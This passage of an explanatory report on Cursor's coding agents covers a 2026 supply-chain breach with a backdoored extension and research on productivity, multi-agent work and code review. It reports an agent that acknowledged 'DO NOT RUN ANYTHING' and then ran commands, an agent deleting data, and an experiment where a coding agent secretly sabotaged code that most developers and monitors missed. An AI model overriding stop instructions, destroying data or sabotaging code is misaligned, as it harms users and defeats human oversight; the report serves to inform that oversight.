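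Crane criticizes both companies but thinks Railway's failures were arguably worse. The hosting changes would have been the most reliable fix. Whatever the model did, a token that could manage only web addresses would have prevented the deletion, and a recent backup stored elsewhere would have limited the damage to a brief interruption. Both measures would also protect against mistakes by a tired employee.

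Crane also lists an incident from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. Cursor's staff admitted there was a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its limits.

### The breach of October and November 2026

A human attacker caused the breach that Cursor disclosed in the autumn. Nothing in the company's account suggests that one of its agents malfunctioned or followed a hidden instruction. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, describes how one stolen key led to others:

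1. Cursor had given Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for its customers, a key to some stored coding traces, which are records of agents' sessions. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy the traces.
2. The traces were mostly from 2025 and came from users who didn't have privacy mode on. A few contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove.
3. Starting with those credentials, the attacker got into some of the online tools that Cursor's staff use. These held old source code, customer support emails and more credentials.
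4. On 29 October, the attacker used a stolen credential to put tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into the cache behind Cursor's extension marketplace.

The first key could read only one store of old data, but that data contained other keys, which gave access to much more. An agent's trace can include whatever its commands printed, so if an agent opened a settings file, a password may still be in the trace a year later. This is another reason to use Runtime Secrets, which Cursor removes from transcripts. By default, Cursor keeps cloud agents' conversations indefinitely, though customers can delete them.

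#### The tampered extension

The marketplace served the tampered extension to at most 5,000 users over about 11 hours, from 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time. Cursor's *Security notice* says the extension tried to install a backdoor by adding the attacker's key to the machine's list of approved remote logins, turning on remote login, and connecting to the attacker's server. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that outside researchers at Phorion and OpenSourceMalware found the same behaviour when they analysed the code.

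The attacker couldn't log in to most machines because turning on remote login requires administrator rights, which the extension usually lacked, and because the malicious code had errors. But the extension still added the key, sent details about the machine to the attacker, and installed scripts that retried the connection about once a minute. Those scripts keep running after a user uninstalls the extension, so Cursor published a tool to remove them and told affected users to replace any credentials on the machine.

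LayerX, a security company, found that any extension could read the API keys and login tokens that Cursor stores, because Cursor didn't keep them in protected storage. A malicious extension might therefore not need a backdoor to steal them. Cursor's notice doesn't list reading these credentials among the things the tampered extension did.

#### What the attacker did not reach

Cursor says the breach did not affect customers' cloud agents, their code repositories, or the Cursor app and its updates. It says the attacker copied traces from under 0.05% of users, and that under 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. These are the company's own findings, although it hired outside investigators to help. According to Rojas, Microsoft said separately that the malicious extension had never been in its own marketplace, and that Anthropic had confirmed its systems were not compromised.

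Other reports support the first part of this account, the breach at Fireworks. Fireworks had two breaches in October, and its investigators blamed a financially motivated criminal group for the first (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Cursor doesn't say which of the two exposed its key. Uber and Notion also traced incidents to Fireworks (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*).

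Cursor has since stopped using Fireworks to run its models, replaced the credentials across its internal systems, and restricted where some of them work so that a thief can't use them elsewhere. The attacker's last known attempt was on 1 November, and Cursor blocked it.

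## Measured effects on speed, code quality and human attention

Cursor's own figures, such as the 35% of its merged pull requests that came from cloud agents and the sixfold increase among heavy users of Projects, count finished changes. They don't measure time spent, code quality or reviewer fatigue. Researchers have studied all three, but none of the experiments below tested Cursor 3. Those that involved Cursor used versions from before April 2026, and the most detailed work on supervising several agents used GitHub Copilot.

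### Timing developers with and without AI

In 2024, Google randomly assigned 96 of its engineers to do the same complex programming task with or without access to three of the company's AI features. Those with access spent about 21% less time on it, though the margin of error was wide (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024, *How much does AI impact development speed?*).

A year later, researchers at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, got the opposite result in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). They had 16 developers do 246 real tasks in open-source projects that the developers had worked on for an average of five years. The developers described each task and estimated how long it would take. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it, which usually meant Cursor Pro with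 Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. This is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speedup, including those in surveys.

Screen recordings show that when developers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. The projects also suited people better than AI, because they averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, some unwritten, which the developers already knew.

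Inexperience with Cursor may not explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had tried it before, but Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who had, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* points out that the only participant with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was 38% faster with AI. The benefit may take more than 50 hours to appear, but one developer's result isn't enough to show that.

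#### The 2026 follow-up

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took an estimated 4% less time, with a plausible range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include the possibility that AI had no effect.

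The true gain is probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing from the study. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some developers. It concluded that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the speedup.

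Running several agents also made it hard to measure how long a task took, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy. A developer might need an hour for each of three tasks by hand, but finish all three together in 90 minutes by running three agents at once. Each task would take 50% longer from start to finish, although the developer would get twice as much done per hour. A fair test of the Agents Window would have to time a whole day's or week's work instead of single tasks.

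### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined how codebases change over months, which a timed task can't show. It covered 806 GitHub projects that had added a Cursor configuration file. The study compared each project's change after adoption with the change over the same months in similar projects, drawn from 1,380 that had not adopted Cursor. This comparison would remove the effect of any general rise in activity across open-source projects. Most of the adoptions happened between August 2024 and March 2025, before Cursor had background agents.

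In the first month, the projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. After two months that gain had disappeared. The effects on quality lasted longer. Warnings from static analysis, which looks for likely faults without running the code, rose by 30%, and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 42%.

More code brings more warnings, so the increase in warnings doesn't show that the code got worse. When He and colleagues accounted for the size of each codebase, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings. It still made the code about 9% more complex than in comparable projects, which is stronger evidence that quality fell.

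Complex code also slowed projects down later, but probably not enough to explain why the early gain vanished. The researchers estimate that complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel Cursor's boost. They suspect that many developers were excited at first, then became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Projects did keep producing more code in months when somebody was still editing the Cursor configuration file. That file shows only that one person set up Cursor, and half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, so one person losing interest could make a big difference.

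#### Sarkar's studies of companies

Companies may be different, since they have paid reviewers and can require staff to keep using a tool. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied tens of thousands of Cursor users. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Schulz's summary on Cursor's own site, reports that companies merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor's agent became the default in February 2025. At that time, the agent still worked in the editor and usually alone. Like Cursor's own figures, this result is based only on a count of pull requests.

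LeadDev reports that users asked the agent to write code in nearly two-thirds of their first messages, while in others they asked it to explain errors or draw up a plan. More experienced developers were slightly more likely to start with a plan, by 1.6 percentage points for each standard deviation of experience, according to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* People who planned first also accepted more of the agent's code. Planning may have improved the code, or these people may have been better at choosing suitable tasks.

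Cursor worked with Sarkar on a later study of 500 companies, covering July 2025 to March 2026. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* reports that better models led developers to use AI more. The period included the releases of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which are much newer than the models in METR's first experiment. But greater use doesn't necessarily mean greater output, and the data end just before Cursor 3 came out.

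#### More commits, fewer extra products

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, from May 2026, follows more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of tools. Autocomplete increased their commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by only 50%.

MIT Sloan attributes the difference to the work people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing changes and launching the product. For example, if half of a 100-hour project is writing code, doing that part 2.8 times as fast cuts the total to about 68 hours. The team can then finish 47% more projects in the same time, rather than 180% more. Speeding up the coding again would help even less, because 50 of the remaining 68 hours are other work.

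The researchers also found more new apps in four app stores, but no increase in overall app use. They did not estimate how autonomous agents affected software releases.

### How much of an agent's code people keep

Projects merged 83.8% of the 567 pull requests written with Claude Code in a study cited by He et al. Agents' code does less well before it reaches a pull request. In SWE-chat, a study of coding sessions cited in *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), only 44% of the code that agents produced survived into commits, and users objected to the agent's actions in 44% of turns.

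Both can be true because developers throw away bad work before they open a pull request. If an agent writes 1,000 lines and the developer keeps 440, the pull request may be merged without comment and would then count as a complete success. The merge rate leaves out much of the developer's work and the tokens used on the other 560 lines.

The average also includes two quite different ways of working. Agents wrote virtually all the committed code in 41% of the sessions, and people wrote all of it in 23%.

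### Agents that have to cooperate

CooperBench, a January 2026 test, measures how well agents do when they arrange the work among themselves instead of having the developer divide it. Pairs of agents did about half as well as one agent given both features. In a small trial with larger groups, Khatua and colleagues found that success on 46 tasks fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

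Some decline is expected because each agent has its own feature that can fail. If two agents succeed together 68.6% of the time and fail independently, each succeeds about 83% of the time. Three should then succeed together on 57% of tasks, and four on 47%. The actual results were well below these figures, which suggests that the agents also interfered with each other, although 46 tasks is a small sample.

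The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which helped them agree on who would edit which lines. Pairs that began with a plan had merge conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the others. But agents could agree on lines without settling what the code should do. In one failure, two agents divided the file correctly but never discussed the values their code would pass to each other. After reading 50 failed runs, the researchers attributed 42% of failures to an agent that had been told of its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code wouldn't exist.

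CooperBench tested GPT-5 and other models from 2025, and later experiments with several agents have gone better. In March 2026, a manager agent with workers in separate worktrees scored higher than a single agent, and in July, Cursor's swarm passed every test in its SQLite experiment. Those agents had a manager or planner, whereas the agents in CooperBench were equals that had to negotiate. The later results therefore support putting a manager or planner in charge, but they don't show that newer models negotiate well. *ParallelPilot*, by Long, Shi and colleagues, cites another study in which tools that were better at finding dependencies between tasks raised the pass rate by 14%, finished 2.1 times as fast and cost 35% less.

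### How many agents one person can keep busy

In the Agents Window, the developer is usually the one in charge. The estimate used earlier for how many agents a developer can handle comes from research on people who control several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's independence by its neglect time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, define this as how long a person can ignore the robot before its performance drops too far. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again. The number of robots that one person can control is the fan-out:

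fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

Suppose a coding agent works for 30 minutes, and the developer then needs ten minutes to read the result and give it a new task. While it works, the developer has time to attend to three others, so the fan-out is 1 + 30/10 = 4. With a fifth agent, attending to every agent once takes 50 minutes. Each agent works for 30 of those minutes and gets attention for ten, so it waits for the other ten. The developer handles six results an hour with either four or five agents.

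The table shows what happens when the agents or the developer get faster.

| Change | Agent works for | Developer needs | Fan-out | Most results per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 min | 10 min | 4 | 6 |
| Agents work twice as fast | 15 min | 10 min | 2.5 | 6 |
| Review takes half as long | 30 min | 5 min | 7 | 12 |
| Both | 15 min | 5 min | 4 | 12 |
| Developer needs 5 extra minutes to recall each task | 30 min | 15 min | 3 | 4 |

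When agents work faster, a developer can use fewer of them at once, and the maximum output stays the same. Someone who runs a single agent benefits by waiting less, but a developer who is already busy all the time gains nothing and can only produce more if review gets quicker.

The formula assumes that every task takes the same time. But two agents may finish together and then neither needs the developer for 20 minutes, so an extra agent can fill some of the gaps. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports that the true maximum is never below the fan-out and can be above it. The order in which the person attends to the robots also matters. If one agent has a question that takes a minute to answer and another has a diff that takes 20 minutes to read, it is better to answer the question first, because that delays the second agent by one minute, while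 reading the diff first would leave the first agent idle for 20.

Robots also differ from coding agents in ways that the formula doesn't account for. A coding agent that has finished can safely wait, but one that has misunderstood the task may spend its 30 minutes building the wrong thing. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue that formulas based on neglect time are inaccurate even for robots, and propose a replacement that takes more account of the human.

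#### What developers actually run

Of the 14 experienced users interviewed for *ParallelPilot*, eight usually ran three sessions at once. Their peaks ranged from three to eight sessions, apart from one person who sent small, separate problems to 20 cloud sessions. By the formula, three agents would suit tasks that run for twice as long as they need attention. All 14 worked in one research organization at Microsoft, and the researchers recruited people who already ran several sessions, so the sample left out anyone who had tried this and given up.

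### Leading a team, or answering interruptions

People often compare a developer with several agents to a team lead, and the comparison fits how many professionals say they work. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) describes experienced developers who enjoy using agents but plan the work, supervise it and keep the design decisions for themselves. These developers were building software for real customers and had seen how long it can take to fix an agent's mistakes in unfamiliar code.

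Some developers like directing several agents because it gets rid of idle time. One developer interviewed for *ParallelPilot* ran five or six agents and was nearly always answering or redirecting one of them, which felt "like you're doing full-time coding again". Others wanted to scale up their work or stay busy.

But all 14 also described downsides. One felt "like a quarterback across three sessions", found it a little more tiring and sometimes missed an alert while focused on another session. Another said that running several features at once would leave your brain "fried quickly". A third went back to a session and couldn't remember what they had asked for. In a separate survey of the 16 participants in the later experiment, 14 found switching between sessions mentally taxing and 15 had trouble reconstructing why an agent had made its decisions.

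A human team is easier to lead than a group of agents in some respects. People remember last month's feedback better than agents do, and a lead can more easily learn whose work needs the closest check. In Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, one developer said that AI had made it necessary to read every pull request as if an intern had written it, because a colleague's good record no longer shows how carefully they checked a given change. Another, who used to teach engineers through review, now felt like "just a pass through back to these LLMs". Agents also come back to the developer within minutes, whereas a colleague might work alone for days.

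#### Can a better window help?

Long and colleagues built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, to make the role easier. It finds dependencies between tasks, suggests an order, shows every agent on a dashboard, and warns the developer when one needs an answer. These features resemble parts of the Agents Window. Each of the 16 developers had 20 minutes to finish up to six tickets with ParallelPilot, and another 20 minutes for six different tickets with Copilot alone.

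Participants finished an average of 5.7 tickets with the tool and 4.2 without it, and completed 63% more tickets per minute. At their busiest, they ran an average of 3.3 agents with the tool and 2.3 without it. They also found it much easier to notice when an agent had finished or needed help, and felt less distracted by switching.

However, the developers did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at correcting an agent that had gone wrong. One worried about giving up control and admitted to "not thinking as hard". The tasks left out reviewing code, managing pull requests and merging, so the 63% covers only the part of the job that a dashboard helps with most. Developers could use several agents in both halves of the experiment, so it doesn't show whether several agents are better than one.

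Another solution is to make waiting for one agent more useful. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) tested Sidecar, a tool that shows suggestions and decisions beside an agent while it works. People using it spent less time away from the agent's tab. Each participant had only one task, but four ran several agents in their normal work, and one described "skipping between conversations" to keep track. The researchers suggest that such a tool could encourage people to focus on one or two agents. When waits are short and the task is hard, that may well be a better use of time than starting more agents.

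### The queue of changes to review

The fan-out formula includes only the attention of the developer who runs the agents. In most teams, somebody else must also review each pull request. If a developer produces six pull requests an hour and each takes a colleague 15 minutes to review, every hour of the developer's work creates 90 minutes of review for colleagues. Long and colleagues cite estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines a minute, while a careful human reader reads 20 to 40.

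Newman and colleagues studied how AI affects code reviewers at a large software company. They interviewed 24 developers, then surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of those who had reviewed code before AI became common, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume, 22% found it easier, and the rest saw no change. The table shows how often reviewers met particular problems compared with before AI became common.

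| Problem | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| There was no evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| The same kinds of mistakes kept appearing | 24% | 32% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

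AI writes fuller descriptions than many people do, and reviewers saw fewer repeated mistakes. But 56% said review left them more mentally drained than before, and 53% had less patience for it. One interviewee said "a switch flipped" and they could no longer sit and read line by line. These are people's recollections at one company, and only about 9% of those invited replied, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which draws on practitioners' public comments, similarly argues that a heavier load reduces reviewers' motivation and that they then read less deeply.

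Reading less deeply is a particular problem with code that looks right. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that secretly sabotaged the code, and 94% didn't notice. Even when a monitor warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code. Developers may also learn less about their own software, which would make plausible mistakes harder to spot in review. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that agents improved productivity but harmed understanding.

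#### Should people stop reviewing?

*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper without new experiments, argues for dropping human review because it is weak. It claims that agents can now find defects, enforce style and spread knowledge more cheaply than people, and that requiring a human to approve agents' code delays everything while giving only the appearance of safety. The sabotage result supports the claim that human review is weak but doesn't show that an agent would have done better.

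*Beyond Code Generation* raises the main objection, which is that a team may have no independent evidence that a change works if one model writes it and another approves it. The paper proposes matching the checks to the risk. A dangerous change might need tests written by people, security scans, approval from the code's owner and a trial release to a few customers, while a routine one might need much less.

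In Newman's survey, 78% of those asked said AI review had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet developers who used it found it no easier to keep up with their queue of pull requests, and if anything slightly harder. This doesn't mean that AI review makes the backlog worse, because people with the longest queues may be the most likely to try it.

The developers in that study found it more useful to move the work back to the code's author. Newman and colleagues recommend that developers go through rounds of AI review and fix the problems it finds before asking a colleague to look. If this means a developer running four agents spends fifteen minutes on each result instead of ten, they can keep only three agents busy and finish four changes an hour instead of six. But colleagues get fewer changes to read, and the developer has already looked at each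 one.
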